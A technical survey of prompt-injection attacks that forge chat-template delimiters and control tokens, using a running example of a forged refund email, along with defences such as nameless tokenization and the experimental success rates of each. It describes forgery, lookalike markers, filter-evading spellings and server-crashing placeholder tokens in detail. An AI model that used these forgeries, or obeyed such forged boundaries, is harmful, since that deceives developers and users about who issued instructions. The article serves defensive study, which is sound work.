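# Forged prompt delimiters and boundary probing in LLM applications: detection and response

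## How prompts mark who is speaking

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes a sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Applications built on LLMs, such as chatbots, coding agents and tools that sort or summarise mail, rarely send the model the user's words alone. An application puts its own instructions first, adds documents it has looked up or results from other programs, and sends everything to the model as one text, called the prompt. The developer trusts the sources of these parts to very different degrees, so the application uses strings or tokens called delimiters to mark where each part ends and the next begins.

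Delimiter forgery means placing a real or imitation delimiter in untrusted text so that the text seems to come from another source. For example, a customer's message can appear to come from the company, or text on a web page can appear to come from the user. Boundary probing means preparing for forgery by sending inputs to learn which delimiters an application uses and how it handles them. Both are part of the wider subject of prompt injection, in which untrusted text steers a model away from what its developer or user wanted.

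### From a list of messages to one sequence

Developers normally give a chat model a list of messages, each with a role that records its source. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, lists five roles: system for messages from OpenAI, developer for the maker of the application, user for end users, assistant for the model's own output, and tool for the output of programs such as a web search. When instructions conflict, the role determines which one the model should follow. System messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages, and tool output has no authority by default.

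The role therefore matters a great deal, but the model receives a row of numbers instead of the list of messages. Two pieces of ordinary software produce these numbers. The chat template turns the list into a single sequence by writing a marker, the role, the content and another marker for each message. The tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in the model's vocabulary. Some vocabulary entries, called control tokens, exist only to mark turns, roles, tool results or reasoning.

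Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a library that runs open models, describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were built from the same base model but use different chat formats. The first wraps each user message in a pair of instruction markers, while the second puts a role marker in front of each speaker's turn. Either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers.

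OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, for example, use a documented format called "harmony". Token 200006 opens a message, 200008 separates the header (which holds the role) from the content, and 200007 closes the message. In OpenAI's worked example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. By the time the model writes its answer, the sequence contains the system message, the developer's request for a friendly tone, the definitions of three functions, the user's question, the model's reasoning, its call to a weather function and the function's reply (sunny, 20 degrees). Only the control tokens and a few words of header separate the function's reply from the rest of the sequence.

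That sequence ends just after the header that opens the assistant's turn. Hugging Face explains that without those last tokens, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. The markers therefore affect the model's behavior even when nobody is attacking.

Each control token has its own reserved number, so text that looks identical on screen can reach the model as different input. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, demonstrates this on Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. The thirteen characters that mark the assistant's turn can be encoded as one reserved number, 32001, or as six ordinary tokens that spell out the same characters. Whether an outsider's text can produce the reserved number depends on how the developer has set up the tokenizer. Even when it cannot, the outsider can write a lookalike, a delimiter that resembles a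 control token but is not encoded as one.

### The tags around an email

Control tokens separate messages, but not the parts of a message, and applications often put several things in one. OpenAI describes the user role as partly "a catch-all for data", so a retrieved document may well be in the same message as the request about it. The developer sets the document apart with an application delimiter, which is ordinary text such as a row of quotation marks, a heading or a pair of tags.

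OpenAI's Model Spec strongly advises developers to put untrusted data in an untrusted_text block where available, and otherwise in YAML, JSON or XML. If untrusted text arrives unmarked, OpenAI wants the model to make its best guess at where that text starts and ends.

A company's support staff might use an assistant to summarise customers' emails. The developer instructs the model to summarise whatever is between an opening and a closing email tag, and never to treat it as orders. For each request, the application writes the opening tag, pastes in the email and writes the closing tag. A customer then sends an email that begins with two lines about a late parcel, followed by an imitation of the closing tag and a sentence, worded like a note from the company, telling the assistant to report that a manager has already approved a full refund. The application pastes in the whole email as usual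 and adds its own closing tag at the end.

The prompt now holds one opening tag and two closing ones. If the model treats the first closing tag as the end of the email, the false sentence falls outside the email, where the developer's own words would normally go. The application held the customer's text separately until it joined the parts of the prompt. The joined text does not record which characters came from the customer, and the real and forged tags can be identical, token for token.

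This weakness was known by May 2023, when Willison called the treatment of prompt injection in a course from OpenAI and the teaching company DeepLearning.AI "very misleading". The course, which taught prompt writing, had presented delimiters around a text to be summarised as a way to avoid prompt injections. The design on its slide is roughly the same as the email assistant's.

A more ambitious sender could imitate the chat format itself instead of the email tags, so that the email appears to end the current turn and open a new one from the user. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of attack. Role spoofing means making a model treat text from one source as if another source had written it. *SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of prompt injection, groups such tricks under "structural spoofing", with separate entries for plain-text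 role labels and section separators, for control tokens, and for counterfeit tool results. An email could also contain a counterfeit tool result, such as a line made to look like the order database's answer. These differences matter to a defender because a filter that removes control tokens does nothing about a line that starts with "System:".

### Who wrote the forgery

In direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile text, while in indirect prompt injection, someone with no access to the application puts it in a document, web page or email that the application processes later. David C's December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

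The refund email is also indirect. The assistant's user is the support worker who asked for the summary. That worker has done nothing wrong and may never scroll far enough to see the forged tag. The sender has no account with the assistant, so the company cannot warn them through it, limit their requests or suspend them. If a support worker had typed the same tag into the assistant's text box, the company could have warned them through their account. If the application attributes every forged delimiter to the logged-in user, it will penalize the target of an indirect attack.

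Pasted text is hard to attribute because the user sends it but may not have written it. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for an email summarizing it. The article ends with an instruction to search the user's mail for "SSN" and forward any matches to a stranger. The user very likely had not noticed that line, even though it arrived in the user's turn and from the user's account. OpenAI recommends that the assistant draft the email, mention the odd request and ask whether the user meant it. The same caution seems right for forged delimiters, at least the first time one appears.

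### Forging, probing and merely mentioning

An application can know who wrote a delimiter without knowing why they wrote it. Suppose the assistant receives three emails, each containing its closing email tag. The first is the refund email, which forges a boundary. The second contains closing tags in different spellings and no instruction, because its author wants to find out which spellings change the reply. The third is from a customer who builds websites, complaining that the company's last message ended with a stray closing email tag. That customer is reporting an important bug, because the stray tag means the application leaks its delimiter.

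MITRE, an American non-profit, lists boundary probing as a separate technique in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The entry, *Special Character Sets*, covers attackers who discover a model's delimiters in order to exploit them later, such as the delimiters that separate retrieved context from user prompts. The broader entry above it, *Discover LLM System Information*, adds that an attacker may get these details from a configuration file or by interacting with the model, and may also look for the full system prompt or keywords that reveal what the application can do.

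Probing is useful mainly when the delimiter is secret. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, note that open-weight models are released with their control tokens and the template that arranges them, so an attacker can look them up. To learn a developer's private tags by experiment, the attacker has to see results, which is harder for someone who only sends emails. If the summary goes only to staff, the sender learns little from it. An assistant that answers customers automatically gives the sender feedback on every attempt. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an attack, and suggests watching for failed tool calls as a sign of the early stages.

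Innocent mentions of control tokens deserve some protection, because crude defences damage them. Yang and colleagues gave five open-weight models 200 tasks that legitimately depend on control-token strings: copy a block of them exactly, name the first, count them, or rewrite the block with them redacted. With no defence, the models got only 8.5% right, partly because a model that reproduces such a string may end its own turn. When a filter deleted the strings from the message beforehand, the score fell to 2.2%. The blocks were synthetic, so the test measures the damage when such text appears, not how often it appears. It is presumably far more common in emails to a software company's support desk than in emails to a florist.

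### The comparison with SQL injection

The refund email resembles a problem that security engineers met decades ago with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. If a website builds a query by pasting a visitor's input between quotation marks, the visitor can type a quotation mark to end the value early, and the database may run whatever follows as a command.

In 2023, OpenAI introduced Chat Markup Language (ChatML), a structured chat format for its models. *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* explained that developers would now send messages with metadata, which the model would still receive as a sequence of tokens. OpenAI's technical note on ChatML survives in a copy posted by the GitHub user edwardzjl (2023), *openai's chat markup language*. The note presents the same conversation in two forms. In the first, the control tokens are separate items in a list, apart from the strings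 of content. In the second, which OpenAI labelled the "unsafe raw string" format, everything is one string, and OpenAI warned that this allows injections from user input "similar to SQL injections". Because ChatML made the source of each piece of text explicit, OpenAI saw an opportunity to "mitigate and eventually solve" injections.

In SQL, parameterised queries solve this problem. The program sends the command and the visitor's input separately, so the database engine cannot interpret the input as a command, whatever characters it contains. This works because the engine follows a fixed grammar, in which the programmer can look up whether a given quotation mark ends a value.

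Part of this carries over to language models. Whether outside text can turn into a control token depends on conventional software and has a definite answer. Yang and colleagues describe this as the one part of the prompt injection problem that allows a guarantee. But no parser enforces the boundaries once the sequence reaches the model. The model infers the structure of each new prompt from what it learned in training about what boundaries usually look like and what usually follows them. The correct rule would be to find the most recent control token and check the role written after it, but Edelman and colleagues found that the models they tested also rely on writing style and on text that merely resembles a boundary. Similarly, OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec's ranking of roles, but no mechanism forces them to follow it.

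David C argues that a model has only a "next token", with no inherent difference between data and instructions, so prompt injection may never go away the way SQL injection largely has. This understates what a well-configured tokenizer can do about real control tokens, but it seems about right for application delimiters. The practical response is to limit what a deceived model can do. For example, an email assistant that only displays summaries can mislead a support worker about a refund, while one connected to the payment system can issue the refund itself.

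### How to measure attacks and detectors

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that make the model do what the attacker wanted. Researchers use different tests to decide whether an attempt succeeded. Yang and colleagues count a success when the injected string appears in the output. In their tests, an instruction with no delimiter succeeded 62.5% of the time, so a high success rate for a forged delimiter means little until one subtracts the rate for the bare instruction.

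Edelman and colleagues use a different baseline, the rate at which a model carries out the same malicious request when the real user makes it. On office tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment for AI agents, Claude Opus 5 carried out 29.7% of the requests when they arrived as forged user messages inside tool results and 28.6% when they came from the user, so the forgeries worked about as well as real user messages. Claude Opus 4.8 carried out 22.0% of the requests when they were forged and 34.8% when they came from the user, so it did discount the forged messages somewhat. These tests let the attacker insert any characters, and a real application that filters or escapes tool output might fare better.

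Detectors need two further measures. The true positive rate is the share of real attempts that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent inputs that it flags:

- true positive rate = flagged attempts ÷ all attempts
- false positive rate = flagged innocent inputs ÷ all innocent inputs

Neither one gives the attack success rate. A detector could flag 95% of attempts and miss exactly the 5% that work.

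A low false positive rate can also produce far more false alarms than correct detections when forgeries are rare. Suppose the email assistant handles 100,000 emails a day, of which ten contain a forged tag, and its detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. On an average day, the detector flags nine or ten of the forgeries, along with about a thousand emails from customers who did nothing wrong.

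## Forged control tokens and the tokenizer

A sender can imitate the chat format instead of the email tags by typing the characters that the model's template uses to close one turn and open another. On many systems, the tokenizer converts those characters into real control tokens, identical to the ones the server adds. This happens before the model receives any input, so whoever runs the server can prevent it.

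### How typed characters become a control token

Suppose the company runs an open-weight model on its own machines, with popular open-source software and the default settings. The email then goes through four steps:

1. The application places the email in the content of a message.
2. The chat template joins all the messages into one string. It spells out its own markers as text, so the marker that opens a turn is, for the moment, a dozen characters like any others.
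3. The tokenizer searches the whole string for the spellings of control tokens. It has a table that pairs each spelling with a reserved number, or identifier, and it replaces every match with the identifier.
4. The tokenizer cuts the remaining text into ordinary tokens.

The third step causes the problem. When the tokenizer searches the string, the template has already mixed its own markers with the sender's. Both have the same spelling, so the tokenizer gives them the same identifiers. The model then receives a sequence in which the customer's email ends early and a new turn begins.

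Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, confirmed this on version 0.11.0 of vLLM, a widely used program for running models on a server. They tried six chat and tool markers in both user messages and tool output, and every one reached the model as a control token. They also point out that the request, the prompt text and the audit log look the same however the tokenizer encodes the marker. A reviewer who reads the refund email in such a log therefore needs the token identifiers as well as the text to tell whether the model received a forged control token or only the characters that spell one.

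### An error that works as a detector

OpenAI publishes its own tokenizer, tiktoken, as a free library, and the repository refers developers to a file called core.py for its documentation. Like most libraries, tiktoken calls control tokens "special tokens". When a piece of text contains the spelling of one, the main encoding function can do any of three things:

- **Raise an error.** This is the default. The function stops and produces a message that includes the string it found.
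- **Encode the string as ordinary text.** The developer gets this by passing an empty list of disallowed tokens. The marker for the end of a text, for example, becomes seven ordinary tokens.
- **Encode the string as a control token.** The developer has to allow this, either for particular tokens or for all of them. The same marker then becomes the single number 50256.

OpenAI explains the default in a comment in the file, warning that control tokens "can be used to trick a model into doing something we don't want".

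OpenAI seems to have meant the error as a safeguard, but applications can also use it to detect forged control tokens. The check runs before the text reaches the model, takes almost no compute, and uses the exact list of control strings for that vocabulary. It raises few false alarms because it looks for exact matches, and these strings should almost never appear in a florist's inbox. The application can catch the error, record the string and who sent it, and then encode the text again with the check switched off so that the customer still gets an answer.

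tiktoken's error isn't triggered by misspelled markers, and it can be triggered by innocent mentions, as FergusFettes (2024) found in *Add allowed-special* when counting the tokens in a file. The search stops at the first match, so the message includes only one string even if the text contains twenty. Because tiktoken raises Python's general `ValueError`, a program has to check the wording of the message to identify the problem. In May 2024, a GitHub user asked OpenAI to give the error its own class.

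The check's most important limit is that it only helps if the application encodes outside text separately. If the application joins the whole prompt before encoding it, the template's genuine markers trigger the error on every request, and the developer has to disable the check. Some libraries disable it anyway. PyTorch's fine-tuning library, torchtune, does this and encodes control strings as ordinary text, which keeps forged control tokens from reaching the model but leaves no record of the attempt.

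### The Hugging Face setting and what it misses

Most open-weight models come with tokenizers for Hugging Face's library, which has the opposite default. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* documentation describes a setting called split_special_tokens that is off by default. Turning it on makes the tokenizer split a typed control string into ordinary tokens instead of silently converting it into a control token. Willison pointed out this setting in 2024 but thought it better to let the library's own template function build the prompt. Willison expected that function to handle the problem correctly, but wanted confirmation.

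Yang and colleagues tested whether users can forge control tokens by typing their spellings into a message. They took the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub and excluded 120 that had no chat template and 24 whose tokenizers would not load without running the publisher's code. For each of the remaining 256, they ran sample conversations through the template to see which control tokens it writes. They then put the spellings of those tokens into a user message on their own, inside a sentence, repeated, between line breaks and in several Unicode variants. All 256 tokenizers turned at least one of these strings into a control token. For 99.6% of the models, this also happened when the strings went through the template function.

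When every test was repeated with split_special_tokens switched on, 56.6% of the tokenizers still allowed a control token to be forged. The setting only affects tokens that the model's publisher has labelled as special, and more than half of the publishers had left at least one control token unlabelled. The unlabelled tokens were most often the markers around tool calls, tool results and the model's reasoning. This is a serious gap for agents because most untrusted text reaches them through tool results.

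The gap probably exists because the label also affects output. When a program turns a model's output back into text, Hugging Face's library can leave out every token labelled special. An agent framework must find the tool-call markers in that text to run the call, so the publisher has a good reason not to label them special, but leaving them unlabelled also removes the input protection.

Exposure varies widely between model families. With the setting on, Yang and colleagues could still forge control tokens on 84.7% of the 59 Qwen models and 72.2% of the 18 DeepSeek models, but on none of the 16 models from Meta, Google and OpenAI. In a separate count with a similar result, Zhan and colleagues found that 255 of 400 popular chat models had tool or reasoning markers that an attacker could forge despite the setting, with a median of four such markers for each distinct tokenizer configuration.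 On the four models where the team compared them, however, a forged tool result succeeded 18 to 51 percentage points less often than a forged system turn.

These audits seem to contradict a common description of modern chat formats. Edelman and colleagues, for example, write that control tokens can enter a prompt only through the template and can never appear inside message content. The formats are supposed to work that way, and a provider can enforce the rule by encoding each message separately, with tiktoken's check on or with control strings treated as ordinary text. But the files of an open-weight model do not enforce it. When Yang's team tested those files as downloaded, using the library calls that developers normally use, the rule failed. The description may well be right for the big hosted services, but their customers cannot easily check, because they send text and never see the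 token identifiers.

A company that runs its own model can check in a few minutes by rendering the same conversation twice, once with a control string inside a message and once without, and looking for the reserved identifier in the output. Zhan and colleagues used essentially this test for their count. The test is worth running on every control token in the vocabulary, including the tool and reasoning markers, with the software that handles real requests.

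### Crashed servers

Forged control tokens can also break the software around the model. In *Token Injection*, presented at the Black Hat Europe security conference in 2025, Ding, Xu and colleagues reported that a short text message could crash several of the programs that companies use to run models. Models that accept pictures and video use control tokens as placeholders for them. When the researchers typed these placeholders into a text-only request, the server tried to process media that did not exist. On vLLM and Ollama, one request crashed the entire engine, which may be serving hundreds of users. The researchers also demonstrated the problem on commercial cloud platforms, including Microsoft's and Google's.

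Ding and colleagues had told the vendors in July and August 2025. By the time of the talk, they listed Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA's platform and vLLM as fixed, while several open-source projects had not replied. vLLM may not have been fully fixed by then, since OSV's *vLLM* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists every version from 0.6.1 until 0.20.0 as vulnerable. The project's own advisory (vLLM, 2026) came out in May 2026 and credits Ding and Xu. Ding and colleagues also looked for ways to read or alter other users' conversations and found none, but they tested from the outside and think the question needs deeper study.

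A filter should cover every control token. A defender who thinks only about role spoofing would block the turn markers and might well leave the image placeholders unfiltered.

Ding and colleagues reported that about 0% of open-source models use Hugging Face's protection, and that the serving software would not start with it on. If a server did apply the setting to the finished prompt, the tokenizer would split the template's genuine markers along with the forged ones, and the prompt would lose the structure the model learned in training.

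### Nameless tokenization

Yang and colleagues propose a method that keeps the template's markers and covers every control token, whatever its label. A control token normally has a spelling and an identifier. They take away the spelling, so that no text can refer to the token, and let the template write the identifier directly. The method, which they call nameless tokenization, works as follows:

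1. Make a copy of the tokenizer and empty the table that pairs spellings with reserved identifiers. Also remove the last stage of the tokenizer, which adds sentence markers by itself. This copy is the content encoder. It cuts text into the same ordinary tokens as before, but has no route from a string to a control token.
2. Run the chat template with a placeholder where each message would go. The result contains no outside text yet, so the template must have written every control string in it.
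3. Cut the result at those control strings, and write their identifiers straight into the final sequence.
4. Put the messages back in place of the placeholders, and run everything between the control tokens through the content encoder in the longest possible stretches.

The long stretches matter because a tokenizer may split a word differently depending on the text just before it. If the method encoded the template's text and the message separately, the model could receive slightly unfamiliar tokens where the two meet.

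The guarantee is easy to state. Let C be the set of reserved identifiers that the template writes, and E(t) the identifiers that an encoder produces from a text t. Nobody can forge a control token if

E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t that an attacker can choose.

A standard tokenizer produces a control token when the text contains that token's spelling. The content encoder produces none for any text, so nobody has to list the attacks. A test used 16,415 variations on control strings, with changes of case, invisible characters and unusual Unicode forms. With no defence, 27.3% of them produced a control token, compared with 5.1% with split_special_tokens and none with nameless tokenization.

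In the email assistant, the model would receive the sender's forged marker as the characters they typed, inside the message where the application put the email. Emails without control strings would produce the same tokens as before. In the team's tests, this held for every attack-free prompt on five models from five families.

Zhan and colleagues built a similar encoder and ran into several problems. In Kimi-K2, a Chinese open-weight model, five tool markers are in the ordinary vocabulary, so emptying the table would not be enough. The encoder has to refuse those five identifiers and find another way to cut the string. Calling the inner part of the tokenizer directly would bypass the table, but it drops leading spaces and some accents and deletes emoji. These errors don't appear with plain control strings, which are what a developer would probably test. The application also has to send identifiers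 rather than text to the server, because the server would tokenize text again and convert the forged markers.

### Comparison with stripping, masking and escaping

Most developers would probably choose the simpler fix of editing the message before tokenization. Stripping deletes control strings, masking replaces them with a neutral placeholder, and escaping swaps their characters for full-width ones that look almost the same. Yang and colleagues compared all three with nameless tokenization on Gemma-4-31B, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-3-8B, Qwen-3.8-27B and GPT-OSS-20B.

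Each model had to do 296 small tasks, such as deciding whether a review was positive. The attack was an instruction at the end of the text to ignore the task and print a code. Only the delimiter before that instruction changed. The forged user turn, for example, closed the real turn, added a short fake reply from the assistant and opened a new user turn. The last column gives the accuracy on the team's separate test of innocent text that contains control strings.

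| Treatment of control strings | No delimiter | Lookalike | Forged user turn | Forged system turn | Forged tool result | Accuracy on text with delimiters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 93.0% | 99.9% | 46.9% | 33.1% | 8.5% |
| Strip | 62.2% | 93.0% | 74.6% | 64.5% | 34.0% | 2.2% |
| Mask | 62.2% | 93.0% | 77.8% | 61.8% | 64.4% | 23.0% |
| Escape | 62.3% | 93.0% | 94.7% | 59.7% | 23.8% | 24.1% |
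| Nameless | 62.4% | 93.0% | 92.8% | 68.0% | 7.4% | 59.9% |

The attack columns show average success rates, so lower is better. The figures for forged tool results come from only two models, because the other models' templates have no tool role.

None of the treatments noticeably reduced accuracy on the ordinary tasks, which stayed between 88.6% and 89.1%. But they did cause problems with innocent text that contained control strings. When asked to copy such text exactly, the models succeeded 74.0% of the time with nameless tokenization and never with the other three treatments. If a customer reports that the company's chatbot keeps printing a stray turn marker, stripping deletes the marker from the report, so the support worker can't see what the customer is complaining about. Masking did slightly better than nameless tokenization when the task was to redact the strings, presumably because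 masking had already done most of the redaction.

Nameless tokenization is a disappointing defence here. A forged user turn still succeeds 92.8% of the time, even though every control token in it has become ordinary text. Stripping does better, at 74.6%, but about two thirds of that advantage comes from one model, Ministral. The advantage would also not last long, because attackers only have to misspell the marker, and these lookalikes succeed 93.0% of the time under all four treatments.

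Removing the control tokens from the forged system turn made it work better, raising its average success rate from 46.9% to 68.0%. The rate rose from 25.7% to 90.9% on Llama and from 8.8% to 51.7% on Gemma, but fell from 100% to 71.3% on Qwen. Yang and colleagues observe that without these tokens, the delimiter text stays inside the live turn. With real control tokens, the instruction sits in a system turn mid-conversation, followed by an empty user turn, and some models seem to ignore an instruction placed there. When the markers are only text, the same instruction is part of the user's own message, where requests normally appear.

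This is less serious than it looks, because the other three treatments also raised the figure, to between 59.7% and 64.5%, and an attacker has no reason to use an attack that succeeds 68.0% of the time when a lookalike of a user turn achieves 93.0%. Defenders still should not assume that neutralising a forgery can never make things worse. On Ministral, masking raised the success rate of forged tool results from 0.0% to 76.7%.

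### When the identifier matters

The same experiment separates the effect of real control tokens from the effect of text that looks like a boundary. The instruction succeeded 62.4% of the time alone, 92.8% behind delimiters made of ordinary text, and 99.9% behind real control tokens. The look of a delimiter therefore added 30.4 points, and real control tokens added only 7.1 more. Nearly all of those 7.1 points came from Ministral. On the other four models, the text version already worked at least 98% of the time, so real control tokens could add at most 2 points.

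That result depends heavily on the prompt. The models' instructions described the task and did not warn them about anything in the user's message. Yang and colleagues then added a short warning that the message was data and that the model should ignore any instructions inside it. The success rates changed as follows:

| Model | No delimiter | Lookalike | Forged user turn | Forged user turn with nameless tokenization |
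|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0% | 2.0% | 8.1% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1% | 54.1% | 98.3% | 50.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0% | 23.0% | 99.0% | 23.3% |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 65.2% | 36.1% | 45.9% | 41.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% |

On Llama and Ministral, the warning almost completely stopped the undisguised instruction but did not stop a forged turn with real control tokens. A plausible reason is that the warning covers the user's message, and the model uses control tokens to identify where that message ends. Text after a real control token would then no longer look like part of the data. When the marker is only text, the model can more easily treat it as part of the message to ignore, and the warning reduced the attack's success rate by roughly half on Llama and three quarters on Ministral. On Qwen, the warning had the largest effect on forged tool results,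 whose success rate fell from 53.4% to 0.7%.

The warning and the tokenizer fix work much better together than apart, at least on some models. The fix added little on Gemma once the warning was in place, and nothing helped GPT-OSS-20B. Against the exact forged turn, stripping and masking worked at least as well as nameless tokenization on every model except Qwen, where the forgery succeeded 66.6% of the time with stripping and 59.1% with masking. Lookalikes again got past all the treatments at about the same rate. The main advantage of nameless tokenization over stripping is therefore that it leaves harmless text intact.

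Zhan and colleagues found that the identifier had a much larger effect, without any special warning in the prompt. Their attacker controlled the output of a tool, which models learn to trust less than a user's message. The forged text closed the tool's turn, opened a system turn with a harmful instruction, and reopened a user turn. The team compared prompts with identical characters, in which the forged markers reached the model either as control tokens or as ordinary text. They also split other words into extra pieces to rule out the number of tokens as the explanation.

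On Llama-3.1-8B, the forgery succeeded 98.2% of the time with control tokens and 39.7% without them. Control tokens raised the success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of the four model families. On the fourth, represented by Qwen3-8B, they added at most 8 points, but the gain for harmful actions rose to 50 points when the model's reasoning was switched off. The model could apparently recognize a new turn from the text alone, but only if it reasoned first. In a separate test with longer agent tasks, control tokens added 10 points on Qwen3-8B and 7 on the larger Qwen3-32B.

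These results are compatible with the 7.1 points. If a model already tends to obey text in a certain place, as it does with an unguarded user message, the attacker hardly needs a control token. A forged boundary helps the attacker far more when the model has reason to distrust the text, either because a tool produced it or because the developer has said it is data. The email assistant should fall into this second case, since its developer has told the model never to treat emails as orders.

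A determined attacker can still regain much of the attack's effectiveness after the fix. Zhan and colleagues tried 115 to 133 alternative spellings of the markers on each of four models whose tokenizers no longer produced control tokens from outside text. For harmful actions, the best spelling came within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the original attack. On three of the models, that spelling replaced each marker with an ordinary token that looks nothing like a marker but has a similar internal representation in the model, so a filter that looks for marker-like text would probably miss it. The search requires access to the model's weights, which anyone can download for an open-weight model.

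Training can stop more forgeries than changes to the tokenizer. Yang and colleagues also tested a model trained with ASIDE, a method that gives instructions and data different internal representations. Every type of forgery failed at least 99.7% of the time, with or without nameless tokenization, but accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 86.1% to 74.7%. On the same model without ASIDE, nameless tokenization cut the success rate of forged system turns from 98.0% to 66.6% without reducing accuracy.

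## Why models obey delimiters that are only text

Many models follow forged delimiters even after the company has fixed its tokenizer so that nothing a customer types can become a control token. The genuine boundaries then have reserved token IDs and the forged ones do not, so the model has the information it needs to tell them apart. Yang and colleagues found that an instruction behind misspelled markers succeeded 93.0% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the instruction alone.

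*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gave the name "role confusion" to the underlying failure, in which a model treats text as if it came from a different source than the one the prompt records. Role spoofing is the attack that exploits it. A customer doesn't need a control token if the email can make the model treat a sentence as the support worker's own request.

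### Forged user messages in tool results

Edelman and colleagues measured role spoofing on six commercial models, using office tasks from AgentDojo. In each run, an agent works on a user's request and reads a tool result that contains an adversarial task, such as forwarding a security code from the user's inbox to a stranger. Some models refuse such tasks no matter who asks, so the baseline is how often the models complied when the real user asked for the adversarial task after the agent had finished the original request.

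In the injected version, the tool result contained a fake reply from the agent, followed by a fake user message requesting the adversarial task. All the forged markers were ordinary text. The ratio is the injection rate divided by the control rate. A higher ratio means the model discounted the forgery less, and the table starts with the highest.

| Model | Ratio | Forged user asks (injection) | Real user asks (control) |
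|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |

Four of the six models obeyed a forged user nearly as often as a real one. The 103.6% for Opus 5 is within the margin of error, so it probably doesn't mean that the model obeys forged messages more often than real ones. Sonnet 5 discounted the forged messages about as much as Opus 4.8 did, but it still carried out 43.2% of the tasks, more than Opus 5 did for its real user.

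The set-up favoured the attacker because it left line breaks and quotation marks in the tool result unchanged. AgentDojo normally writes tool results in YAML, a data format that escapes these characters. With YAML restored, the forgery still worked on GPT-5.4 at 86.6% of the control rate, but the team did not get it to work on Opus 5. With JSON, which also escaped line breaks and quotation marks, it worked at 82.6% of the control rate on GPT-5.4 and 83.6% on Opus 5. The 95% confidence intervals for the two JSON figures run from about 75% to 92%. Escaping seems to help somewhat, though it is unclear why YAML protected Opus 5 when JSON did not.

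Edelman's team removed the problem of refusals with a simpler test. They drew the user's task and the adversarial task from the same pool of 24, so the agent had no reason to accept one and refuse the other. A typical task was to read the latest email and add any meeting in it to the calendar. Each task ended in a specific tool call, which showed which of the two the agent had carried out. The forgery succeeded every time on GPT-5.4, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and more than 98% of the time on Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The lowest success rate was 72.5%, on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that model showed almost no resistance on AgentDojo, so a good score on one kind of task may not generalise to others.

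### Content and structure

In an ordinary conversation, several cues show who wrote a message, and they nearly always agree. Edelman and colleagues sort them into content cues and structure cues. Content cues are the style and meaning of the text. For example, a short request probably comes from a user, and a block of JSON probably comes from a tool. Structure cues are the tokens around the text, including the real control tokens and anything that resembles them.

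Their "Who Said What" test separates the two groups by asking the model about a conversation instead of giving it a task. The researchers pick a few words that occur only once in the conversation, then ask whether the message containing them was a tool result. The model has to answer yes or no. They prepare the conversations in two ways:

- **Misleading content.** They take several consecutive messages from a realistic agent conversation and put all the text into one message, with no markers between the parts. A passage that reads like a user's request may then be inside a tool result.
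- **Fake structure.** They fill every message with random web text, so that style gives no clue to the sender, and surround part of it with imitation markers and role words. They try several styles of marker on each model and report the most effective.

Models differed widely in what misled them. Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely fell for misleading content, but it did fall for fake structure. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with fake structure. The AgentDojo forgery combined imitation markers with text phrased like a user's request, which would explain why it worked on models with such different weaknesses.

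These scores are less reliable than the AgentDojo figures. Edelman and colleagues warn that the results depend on how they word the question, and that a model may rely on different cues in different settings. A defender could reasonably conclude that both kinds of cue matter, but not that a particular model is safe from one of them.

### Why training leaves the gap

Edelman and colleagues proved that a very small network, a transformer with two layers, can follow the correct rule (read the role after the latest control token) perfectly in any conversation up to a fixed length. Their proof also helps to explain why a much larger model might fail to learn it. In simplified form, their network gives each message a score

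z = (1 − w)C + wr

and treats the message as the user's if z is positive and as a tool's if z is negative. C is the content score, an average over nearby words of log(p_user ÷ p_tool), where the two probabilities are how often users and tools write that word. The structural score r is +1 if the network looks up the role and finds "user", and −1 if it finds "tool". The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the network relies on structure.

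One more setting, η, controls the lookup. With η = 0, the network reads only roles that follow a real control token, while with η = 1 it also reads roles that follow an imitation. If the training conversations contain no imitations, both settings produce identical scores on all of them, so training cannot favour the safe setting over the unsafe one, however many conversations it includes.

To see what training does, the team taught small transformers an artificial language in which users and tools draw their words from different distributions. Training had three stages. In the first, which imitated web text, 90% of documents had no separators between speakers and 10% had separators made of ordinary tokens. The second used conversations with real control tokens. In the third, half of the documents had a user or tool message filled with the other role's words, and the transformers learned to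 respond to the true role despite the wording.

After the second stage, the networks handled normal conversations and fake structure almost perfectly but failed on misleading content. The third stage fixed the content problem, as intended, but the networks then started to fail on fake structure. Forgeries that combined fake structure with misleading content worked both before and after the third stage, with only a small drop in success. To identify the speaker, the networks at first attended mostly to nearby words, and later to the most recent role word after anything that resembled the start of a message.

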